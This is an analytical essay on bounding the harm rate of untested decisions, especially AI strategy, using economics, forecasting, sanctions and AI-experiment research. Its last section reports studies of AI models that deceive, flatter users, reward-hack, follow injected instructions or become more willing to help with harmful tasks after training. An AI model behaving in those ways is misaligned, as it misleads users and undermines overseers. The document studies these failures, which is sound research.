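The economist Charles Manski developed a way to work out what data can show when some outcomes are missing, without assuming anything about the missing ones. It applies directly to untested decisions. Let *s* be the share of decisions that researchers have tested, *h* the harm rate among those, and *u* the unknown harm rate among the rest. The harm rate among all decisions is the weighted average

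*H* = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*u*.

Trials tell us *h* but nothing about *u*, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

*sh* ≤ *H* ≤ *sh* + (1 − *s*).

If researchers have tested 30% of decisions and found a harm rate of 10%, then *s* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.1. The harm rate across all decisions has a lower bound of 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%, if no untested decision does harm, and an upper bound of 3% + 70% = 73%, if they all do. For the untested decisions alone, the bounds are 0% and 100%.

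The distance between the bounds is 1 − *s*, the share of decisions that are untested. Larger or better trials of the same practices would estimate *h*, the harm rate among tested decisions, more precisely, but could not bring the bounds closer together. For AI strategy decisions *s* is zero, so the formula allows any harm rate. Treating AI decisions as the untested part of a wider class gives the same result, because the relevant rate is then *u*, the rate among untested decisions, rather than *H*, the rate for the whole class.

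Any narrower range depends on an assumption about how the tested and untested decisions differ. The table shows the results of several such assumptions in the example.

| Assumption about untested decisions | Harm rate, untested | Harm rate, all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 3% to 73% |
| They do harm exactly as often as tested ones | 10% | 10% |
| They do harm no more often | 0% to 10% | 3% to 10% |
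| They do harm at least as often | 10% to 100% | 10% to 73% |
| Their odds of harm are within a factor of three | 3.6% to 25% | 5.5% to 20.5% |

These differences can change a decision. The earlier break-even harm rate was 15%, assuming that harms are three times as large as benefits and 40% of results are null. Someone who assumes that untested decisions do harm no more often than tested ones can act, because the harm rate is then at most 10%. But if they allow the odds of harm to differ by a factor of three, the rate could be anywhere from 3.6% to 25%, so they can't tell whether to act.

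The assumption that tested and untested decisions have equal rates is premise 3 of the borrowed-rate argument in numerical form. It would be credible if researchers chose which practices to test at random, but they don't. Assuming that the untested rate is no higher than the tested one would be credible if doubt about a practice were the main reason for testing it. That may hold for long-established medical practices, but it is hard to extend to AI decisions that have had no pilot or ethics review. The opposite assumption, that untested decisions do harm at least as often as tested ones, fits this lack of screening better, but it leaves the upper bound at 100%.

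Limiting how far the odds can differ may be the most reasonable approach, since it doesn't require knowing which kind of selection is stronger. But the factor of three is arbitrary. A factor of ten would widen the range for untested decisions to about 1–53%, and no data on AI strategy show which factor is right.

Differences in how much testing takes place could also narrow the bounds. Suppose a funder began to require trials, researchers tested 80% of its new programmes, and 12% of those tested did harm. Between 9.6% and 29.6% of all the new programmes would then be harmful. If the new programmes were otherwise like the earlier ones, that range would apply to the earlier ones too, even though researchers had tested only 30% of them. This method needs a group of decisions with a high rate of testing, and AI strategy has none.

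Another approach is to look for patterns in the trials. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a research network on governance, describes two ways to generalize a result. Researchers can compare effects between groups with different characteristics, or they can deliberately vary the conditions they think matter. If harm rates rose steadily with the time before results became visible, for example, researchers could extend the trend to AI decisions. But few trials follow people for decades, so they would have to assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

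Forecasts might help where trials are impossible. Vivalt told Wiblin that researchers' forecasts of trial results were quite accurate on average, though individuals were often far off. She suggested using the average forecast as a benchmark for programmes without trials. But she could check forecasts only for programmes that had trials, so their accuracy elsewhere is again an assumption. She also found that policymakers accept good news more readily than bad. Those who expected a programme to raise school enrolment by three percentage points would believe a result of five, but if the result was one, they might settle on two. AI strategists with the same habit would learn too little from any warnings they received.

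### How often the sign carries over between similar programmes

Research on development aid has tested how well results carry over between settings. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) used a large collection of studies to measure how much the effects of one type of aid programme vary. The studies cover 20 types, including school meals, microfinance and cash payments to poor families. She also asked how often one study's result would correctly predict whether a similar programme helps or harms elsewhere.

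The prediction was right 61% of the time for the typical combination of programme and outcome, according to Collins's summary of the published article, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An earlier version of the analysis, in slides by Vivalt (2019) with the same title, gave 67%.

Predictability varies widely around the typical figure. In the 2019 version, the sign of the effect was at least 90% predictable for only a few combinations, such as bed nets and malaria, or cash payments tied to school attendance and enrolment. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss. The size of an effect is even harder to predict. A post on the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) blog reports that predictions from earlier studies seldom came within 50% of the later result.

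Small samples explain little of this. Only 9% of the variation in the 2019 analysis came from sampling error, the kind of noise that larger trials reduce. The rest reflected real differences between programmes, places and ways of measuring. Vivalt therefore bases her predictions on a random-effects model, in which each setting has its own true effect. These effects follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*. If we know both numbers, the chance that the effect in a new setting has the same sign as the average is

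Φ(|*μ*|/*τ*),

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the earlier calculation of sign errors. If the effects vary by half as much as their average, the chance is 98%. It falls to 84% when they vary by as much as the average, and to 69% when they vary by twice as much. In this simplified model, a figure between 61% and 67% means that the true effects vary by roughly two to four times their average. Someone who knows that a programme helps on average then knows little about whether it will help in a particular place.

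Many of the effects are close to zero, where a small change is enough to reverse the sign, so getting the sign wrong more than a third of the time does not mean that a third of aid programmes do clear harm. An early draft of Vivalt's paper, quoted in the EA Forum post *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, gives a better idea of how often one clear result contradicts another. After a significant positive result, the next study of the same kind of programme found a significant positive effect 32% of the time, a significant negative effect 7% of the time, and no significant effect the remaining 61% of the time. Reversals therefore made up 7 of every 39 significant results, or about 18%.

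Some researchers doubt that such comparisons measure what they appear to. *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut* reports that the economist Rachel Glennerster thinks the problem is much smaller than Vivalt does and isn't convinced by Vivalt's way of measuring it. In an article with Mary Ann Bates, Glennerster recommends asking why a programme worked and whether the same conditions hold in the new place, instead of expecting its whole effect to repeat. *Sign congruence, external validity, and replication* argues that comparing two studies' results can show whether an effect carries over only if the studies have essentially the same design. Otherwise the sign might change because the researchers measured something different, even if the programme works equally well in both places.

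These objections could mean that the signs carry over better than the 61% figure indicates. But they would support borrowing a rate for AI only if someone explained why heart drugs do harm and showed that export controls can fail for the same reasons.

A field's harm rate could be stable even if nobody can predict which interventions do harm. A hospital, for example, may have a surgical death rate that hardly changes from year to year without being able to predict which patients will die. Vivalt's results show how much effects vary between settings for one type of programme, but to borrow a rate for AI, we need to know how much harm rates vary between fields.

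### An example with four fields

The following calculation is original to this reference and uses illustrative rates. Suppose researchers knew that the exact harm rates in four fields were 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%, but had no data on a fifth field, AI strategy. A random-effects model treats all five rates as draws from one distribution, so researchers can use the four known rates to estimate the distribution's centre and how far a new field's rate might be from it.

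A harm rate can't be below 0% or above 100%, so a bell curve fits harm rates poorly. The usual solution is to convert each rate *h* to its log-odds, ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)), which can take any value.

| Harm rate | Odds of harm | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 0.250 | −1.39 |
| 33% | 0.493 | −0.71 |

The average of the log-odds is *m* = −1.81, which converts back to a harm rate of about 14%. Their standard deviation is *d* = 0.97. A 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the rate of a new field 95% of the time, is

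*m* ± *t* × *d* × √(1 + 1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of fields. The 1 under the square root allows for the new field's own distance from the centre, and the 1/*n* allows for error in the estimated centre. With only four fields, the estimate of *d* is itself rough, so *t* is 3.18 instead of the familiar 1.96. The interval runs from −5.27 to 1.65 on the log-odds scale, which converts to a harm rate of about 0.5% to 84%.

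Data on more fields would not narrow the interval for AI much. With twenty fields and the same spread, it would still run from about 2% to 57%. Even with an unlimited number, it would run from about 2% to 52%, because the fields differ from one another. It would become much narrower only if harm rates turned out to be similar across fields, or if an observable feature of a field, such as how quickly it gets feedback, predicted its rate.

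Some rates in the interval are more likely than others, with half of the probability between about 7% and 27%. The distribution has a long upper tail, which raises the average rate for a new field to about 21%, well above the centre of 14%. An expected-value calculation should use the average, because it is the overall probability that a decision in the new field does harm. With the earlier threshold of 15%, someone who used the centre instead would act even though the average is above the threshold.

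The interval also depends on the model being right. In *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, Schorfheide and You (2025) used the results of baseline studies to predict those of later validation studies. They found that the uncertainty researchers had reported didn't match how often the predictions were correct. An interval based on four illustrative rates deserves less trust than theirs, especially since the medical evidence alone puts one field's harm rate anywhere between 5% and 20%.

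The calculation's most important assumption is that AI strategy is exchangeable with the four fields, so that someone shown all five harm rates without labels would have no reason to think any one of them was more likely than the others to be AI's. This is a weaker assumption than premise 3 because it allows AI's rate to differ from medicine's, but it still requires that there be no known reason to expect AI's rate to be unusually high or low. Anyone who has such a reason should adjust the estimate. Tripling the odds of harm would raise the central estimate from 14% to 33%, and cutting the odds to a third would lower it to 5%.

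## The record of untested decisions in other fields

Like AI strategists, generals, diplomats and company executives make large, one-off decisions without a control group, often against opponents who react. Their record might be a better guide to AI strategy than medical trials are. Researchers have scored many such judgments and decisions, but the scores measure different things.

Suppose a government is 90% sure that an embargo will make a neighbour withdraw its troops, and the troops stay. The embargo has failed to reach its goal. If most of the government's 90% forecasts are wrong, the government is also miscalibrated, meaning its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. But the embargo is a sign reversal only if it made matters worse, for example because the neighbour would have withdrawn without it.

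### Overconfidence among national security officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, making 63,130 judgments in total. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time, and when they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. Officials who claimed complete certainty were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

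Friedman also calculated each official's Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% throughout. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out that advantage.

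They were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to each pair of questions should total 100%, but across 280 pairs they totaled 110%, so the typical answer was about five percentage points too high. A strategist who asks "how likely is this laboratory to reduce the risk?" may make the same mistake. A five-point error is enough to reverse a decision at Karnofsky's 51/49, although someone who gives such cautious odds may already have allowed for this bias.

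The answers in Friedman's survey were quick and mostly about present facts, and nobody acted on them. Overconfidence was worse on questions about future events, but those may simply have been harder. Studies of more considered judgments disagree. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident, and Nicholas Miller, who found that American intelligence estimates on nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved. In Friedman's survey, spending two minutes reading about earlier participants' errors partly reduced officials' overconfidence. Those who did so averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest.

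The 57% can't be converted directly into a harm rate, because a decision that doesn't help may have no effect rather than do harm. Suppose a strategist is 90% sure that a decision will help and counts the other 10% as harm. By the break-even formula, she should act unless the harm would be more than nine times as large as the benefit. If her confidence is no more reliable than the officials', the chance of benefit falls to 57%. The limit then drops to 1.3 times if the other 43% is all harm, but only to 5.7 times if 10 of those 43 points are harm and the rest are null results. Friedman's data don't show how to divide the 43%, because a statement in a survey is either true or false and has no equivalent of a null result.

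### Political forecasts over 25 years

Specialists with more time and a narrower subject might do better. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely each of about twenty countries and groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. All of these forecasts could be scored by 2022.

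The forecasters were well calibrated, with a typical gap of roughly five percentage points between the probabilities they gave and how often the events happened. This was easier than it sounds, because 65% of their answers were a probability of zero and few of the events they thought unlikely took place. They did less well when they expected something to happen. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were wrong in 15 of the 66 cases where they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, and the other forecasters were wrong in 37 of 83.

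Specialists forecast proliferation more accurately than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. On borders, they were about as accurate as the rest, with scores of 0.097 and 0.092 respectively. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they warn that they had picked easy questions in a calm period of history. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up from the same research programme, also concludes that the high accuracy probably reflects both easy questions and unusually good forecasters.

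In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and other forecasters put it at 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if a war had broken out in that period, the specialists did worse than everyone else. A good record on ordinary events is therefore weak evidence that someone has judged the probability of a rare catastrophe correctly.

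The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. If an event has probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A 10% risk over five years thus becomes 41% over twenty-five. Most people who estimated a risk of at least 10% for the first five years gave figures for later dates that were lower than the formula implies. A strategist who did the same would underestimate the harms of a decision whose benefits come immediately and whose risks recur every year.

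AI strategists need to be well calibrated about the effects of decisions, not only about events. Anyone can check whether North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon, but not whether a treaty made the test less likely, because that depends on what would have happened without the treaty. AI strategists often can't even check whether the event they predicted happened. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that vague wording can make a forecast impossible to score, and "this laboratory will make AI safer" is a vague forecast.

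### When experience makes judgment reliable

Proliferation specialists had an advantage and border specialists had none, so expertise evidently doesn't improve judgment everywhere. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they concluded that whether to trust intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities.

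A predictable environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players often lose hands, but they can learn which bets pay because the odds stay the same from night to night. Kahneman and Klein thought that medicine and firefighting offer fairly reliable cues, and that long-term political forecasting offers almost none. The results on proliferation suggest that their judgment about political forecasting was too sweeping, at least for slow-moving subjects.

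Learning also requires immediate and accurate feedback, as Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making*, drawing partly on the psychologist Robin Hogarth. Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if feedback is prompt and correct, and "wicked" if it is missing, late or misleading. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself, and each new case made him more confident in the practice.

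AI strategy does badly on each of these conditions:

- **Regularity.** The technology, the companies and the governments involved all change within a few years, so a pattern that held for one laboratory may not hold for the next. Some patterns may last, such as rivals copying whatever is cheap and useful.
- **Practice.** A doctor may treat thousands of patients, whereas hardly anyone founds more than one or two AI laboratories or designs more than a few export bans.
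- **Prompt feedback.** The outcome that matters may be decades away.
- **Accurate feedback.** The early news is about funding and users, which is how hidden failures go unnoticed.

Feedback on AI strategy can mislead people as it misled the typhoid doctor. Someone who expects a dangerous AI race might found a careful laboratory to compete in it. If the new competitor makes the other laboratories hurry, the race gets worse, and the founder takes this as proof of having been right.

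Tests for dangerous capabilities are a partial exception. Researchers can run a test many times and quickly find out whether it detects an ability they know a model has. But they can become skilled at building these tests without learning whether the tests reduce the overall risk.

Klein said in the McKinsey Quarterly that most corporate decisions aren't highly predictable but are still far more predictable than the worst cases. This applies to the ordinary management parts of AI strategy, such as hiring and budgeting, but is harder to extend to the question of whether the organisation should exist.

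Poor conditions for learning are a reason to distrust a strategist's confidence, but they don't imply that half of all decisions do harm. If people with no insight chose projects at random from a list, the share of their choices that did harm would be about the same as the share of harmful projects on the list, whether that was 10% or 70%.

### Decisions in organisations

Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, studied completed decisions rather than forecasts. He followed 356 decisions by managers in companies, public agencies and non-profit organisations in the United States and Canada, including new products, equipment purchases, mergers and hospital services, and reported that half of them failed. He counted a decision as a success if the organisation put it into practice and kept to it for two years. To establish whether a decision did harm, Nutt or the decision's participants would still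 have had to say what would have happened otherwise.

By this test, a merger succeeds if the companies complete it, and a new computer system fails if staff go on using the old one. One failure was an air-conditioning manufacturer's attempt to build a solar heat pump, which it abandoned after eight years of looking for a suitable material for one component. The work was wasted, so the project was a null outcome, but there is no sign that it made home heating worse.

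A success on this test can also be harmful. Nutt's sample includes a decision about marketing infant formula to developing nations. If the company carried out its plan in full, the decision counts as a success whatever happened to the infants. Similarly, an AI laboratory still operating two years after its founding would count as a success even if it had made AI more dangerous.

The figure of one half also depends on whether "kept to it" means full use or at least partial use. Nutt reports separate results for four ways managers set a decision's direction. Weighting these by how often managers used each one gives about 51% of decisions still in full use after two years and about 63% in at least partial use. The failure rate is about 49% if only full use counts as success, and about 37% if partial use also counts.

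Nutt did collect opinions of each decision's value, and decisions that people valued more were also used more. These opinions came from people inside the organisation, who could judge a billing system well but would judge effects on outsiders less reliably. Executives also suggested which decisions to study, and most offered one of their own, so they may have left out their worst mistakes. In *Why Decisions Fail*, Nutt adds that the true failure rate may be higher because people tend to cover up failures that never become public.

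His most useful finding may be that 35% of the decisions managers imposed by edict were in full use after two years, compared with 73% when managers involved the people affected. The managers chose their own methods, so the decisions they imposed may have been less popular to begin with. Even if the method caused the whole difference, the finding shows how to get a decision adopted, which helps only if the decision is good.

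### The dispute over economic sanctions

Economic sanctions are closer to AI strategy than new billing systems are. A government imposes them to change the behavior of a whole country, and that rival can adapt. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, became the standard record. The second edition (1990) covers 115 cases since 1914, and the third extends the collection to 174 case studies.

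The researchers scored each case from 1 to 4 on how fully the government imposing sanctions achieved its goals, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. This required at least a 3 on both scales, since 2 × 4 is only 8. In an essay for Cato Unbound, they explain that a case could count as a success even if the government only partly achieved its goals, as long as sanctions made a substantial contribution. In the second edition, 40 of the 115 cases counted as successes, and the published success rate was 34%.

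In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes and accepted five. He counted a case only if the target conceded a significant part of what was demanded, the concession came after the sanctions or the threat of them, and there was no more credible explanation for it. The table applies his objections one at a time, with intermediate rates calculated here from his counts.

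| Change to the coding | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coding | 40 | 115 | 35% |
| Remove 6 cases that were not economic sanctions, mostly trade disputes | 34 | 109 | 31% |
| Count 8 cases without real concessions as failures | 26 | 109 | 24% |
| Credit military force or coups with 18 outcomes | 8 | 109 | 7% |
| Stop counting 3 unclear cases as successes | 5 | 109 | 5% |

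The largest drop comes from the 18 cases where Pape thinks force decided the outcome. One is Rhodesia, where white minority rule ended in 1979 after fourteen years of sanctions and a guerrilla war. Hufbauer and his colleagues counted this as a success for sanctions. Pape points out that the economy held up for ten years and that the government sought a settlement only when the guerrillas grew stronger. They agree on what happened but disagree about what would have happened without the sanctions.

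Elliott replied that the original study had tested whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it by themselves. Pape defended his stricter test in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Both tests are reasonable. A government that already plans to use force may want to know whether sanctions will help, while one that hopes to avoid force needs to know whether they can work alone. However, Pape re-examined only the claimed successes and not the 75 or so failures, so his recoding could lower the success rate but could never raise it.

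Measured success rates also depend on which cases are counted. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, which describes a larger dataset, notes that early studies concentrated on prominent cases, which were prominent because they had dragged on without success. A target willing to give in also has good reason to do so as soon as it is threatened, so a count of imposed sanctions leaves out these easy victories and includes the most stubborn targets.

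A success rate depends on the goal being judged as well as the cases included. Pape separates sanctions, which are meant to make a government change its mind, from measures meant to weaken its armed forces. He judges the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War a failure as a sanction, because it did not turn the public against the government, but a success as economic warfare, because it contributed to Germany's defeat. He also excludes embargoes on specific goods that a rival needs for its military. Chip export controls fit that category best, so neither the 35% nor the 5% is an estimate for them.

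### What a harm count would need

Neither side in the sanctions dispute counted how often sanctions backfired. On the original scale, the lowest score covers a "zero or negative contribution" from sanctions, so a sanction that hardened the target's resolve gets the same score as one that had no effect. Older verdicts can be just as ambiguous. The National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) quotes the sociologist Johan Galtung's conclusion that the "probable effectiveness of economic sanctions is, generally, negative", which could mean that they usually fail or that they usually make things worse.

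Some of the worst harm occurred in cases counted as successes. Hufbauer and his colleagues count Nigeria's blockade of the breakaway state of Biafra as a success because Nigeria won the war. Pape writes that the blockade led to the starvation of two million people and had little effect on the war's outcome.

In medicine, the harm rate could not exceed the share of practices that failed, because the trials judged each practice by what happened to patients. That limit no longer holds when "success" means that a decision was adopted or that a government got what it wanted. In an invented example of how much the two rates can differ, people in each of two fields make 100 decisions and are 90% sure that each one will reach its goal.

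| Result | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached, matters better | 45 | 30 |
| Goal reached, no difference | 5 | 5 |
| Goal reached, matters worse | 0 | 15 |
| Goal missed, matters better | 5 | 0 |
| Goal missed, no difference | 40 | 20 |
| Goal missed, matters worse | 5 | 30 |
| **Failure rate** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Harm rate** | **5%** | **45%** |

People in Fields A and B are equally overconfident and miss their goals equally often, so the fields can't be told apart by failure rate and overconfidence alone. Yet acting is worthwhile in Field A unless the typical harm is more than ten times the typical benefit, while in Field B it is worthwhile only if the harm is less than two-thirds of the benefit.

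The studies of officials, managers and sanctions therefore support lowering confidence in untested decisions, by a fairly large amount for snap judgments that nobody has checked. An AI strategist who feels 90% sure that a decision will help should probably be less sure. The decisions in these studies resemble AI strategy more than medical decisions do, but the studies don't provide a harm rate to replace the 5% to 20% from medicine.

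Sanctions would be the best place to start counting how often untested decisions did harm. The case histories exist, and researchers could split the lowest score in the existing record into "no effect" and "made matters worse", and record harm to civilians separately. They would still have to judge what would have happened without each sanction, and Pape disputed 35 of the 40 successes in that record. At least two groups would need to code the cases independently, and the results would need to include a range wherever they disagreed.

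## AI questions that have been tested by experiment

Researchers have run experiments on several questions that AI strategists argue about. For these questions, they don't have to guess what would have happened otherwise, as they do with sanctions. People usually had expectations beforehand, so the results also show how reliable those expectations were.

### AI tools and experienced developers

How fast AI companies can progress depends partly on how much AI tools speed up their software developers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in a randomized trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug,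 and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI tools for each task.

The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it, which is a sign reversal by the definition used for medical trials. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%. After the trial, the developers still thought that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

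Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. They misjudged only the effect of AI, which is the kind of thing strategists have to forecast.

Their optimism also had some support from earlier experiments, which had found that AI sped up programming by 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks such as building a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues tested real work on projects with more than a million lines of code on average. They found evidence that the projects' size and the developers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown, and they warn against applying the result to other settings. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in completion time ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been small.

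It may also have been temporary. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers using newer tools on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, from the original group (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
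| Second trial, newly recruited (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither new estimate is clearly different from zero, and METR considers both unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit and that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026.

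This is another way that selection into trials can make an intervention look worse than it is. The people who most trusted the tools stayed out of the experiment or withheld their best tasks, leaving the tasks on which AI was expected to help least.

If METR is right about early 2026, the effect changed sign within about a year. A trial of a heart drug can stay relevant for decades because the drug and the human body hardly change, but AI companies replace their tools every few months. A harm rate measured on AI questions could go out of date just as quickly.

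Developers' own estimates are a poor substitute for a trial. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI tools had tripled their speed. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because knowing about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains made them more cautious. The survey can't show whether their answers were more accurate.

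### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Some critics fear that warnings about existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future) will draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

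*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT could have increased both investment and worry about existential risk, so their rising together doesn't show that the talk caused the investment. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who hears the warnings.

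Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested critics' claim that reading about AI catastrophe makes people less worried about AI's present harms. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that the headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about current harms.

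The failed prediction here was pessimistic. The borrowed-rate argument is based only on cases where people expected a benefit and got harm, but people who predict a backfire can be wrong too. Most arguments that AI safety work is net negative consist of such predictions, and nobody has tested most of them. Anyone who discounts a strategist's predictions of benefit because experts are often wrong should discount critics' predictions of harm similarly.

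The experiments measured what individuals said after reading a few headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect, and so might warnings aimed at governments. A parliament has time for only a few bills, so it may have to choose between addressing extinction and biased hiring software even if voters worry about both. The review notes that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

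### Predicting which research idea will work

Funders and laboratories have to choose between research projects before anyone knows the results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well experts can predict which research ideas will work better. The experts read pairs of ideas, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and judged which had scored better on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. The ideas and results came from conference papers.

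The researchers recruited 25 human experts. On questions about language processing, the experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. An AI system that combined a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 with a search tool for papers reached 64.4%. The full test set had 1,585 pairs, but the comparison with humans may have used far fewer, since both percentages would fit a set of 45 pairs, with 22 and 29 correct answers. In a set that small, the experts' score could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction, so they may have had some skill.

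The worse of two ideas can still be better than doing nothing, just as the worse of a new and an established medical treatment can be. So even if the experts were only guessing, it would not follow that half of their preferred ideas did harm.

The pairs may also be harder to judge than a funder's usual choices, because conference papers have passed peer review, which filters out many ideas an expert would easily recognise as bad.

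The researchers could train the AI system on 6,000 other pairs whose results were known, an advantage that AI strategists lack. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar dataset, built from public leaderboards and used to train smaller models.

### Safety training that makes a model worse

Experiments on safety training come closest to testing whether safety work can make things worse. Researchers train a model to behave better, then measure whether it does. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including lying under pressure and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Each agent proposed a training method, tried it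 on a small model, checked the scores and tried again.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

*c* = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before the extra training. A negative *c* means that the training made the behaviour worse. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its success is measured. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

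The agents proposed 1,601 methods, but Chen and colleagues don't give a total for how many made the target behaviour worse. They ranked the methods by the geometric mean of the scores on several benchmarks, and set it to zero if any benchmark showed no improvement. A method that did nothing and a method that did harm could therefore both score zero, just as a medical reversal can be either useless or harmful. Some of their additional tests do separate the two:

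- **A small gain that hid a loss.** One method for reducing deception slightly improved every benchmark used to develop it. The researchers then tested the model with Petri, a tool in which one AI system puts another through invented scenarios and grades the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained model scored 8.1 and the untrained one 7.5, so the training had made it significantly more deceptive.
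- **A large gain on only one test.** The agents developed a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the data a model reads. They worked with a single benchmark and closed 71% of the gap on it. On two others, the defence closed 2% of the gap and *widened* it by 12%.
- **Ten behaviours at once.** In a run with a larger model, agents submitted versions trained to improve on ten safety measures together. In 135 of 340 versions (40%), the model became more willing to help with harmful tasks. But only two of the 340 did worse on any of the ten measures by more than sampling noise.

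The harm rate in that last run is at least 40% if small declines count and below 1% if they don't. Noise makes harms just as hard to count in medical trials.

The study also tested human judgment by asking 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, with up to eight hours each. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. For three of the seven, no idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. Anthropic, where two of the study's authors work, reports that on deception the human ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, closed 85%.

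Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour, and reporting the best of these noisy scores exaggerates how good that method is. But the humans' handicap makes their results relevant to AI strategy, because someone who founds a laboratory also acts on a plausible idea without a chance to test it and try again.

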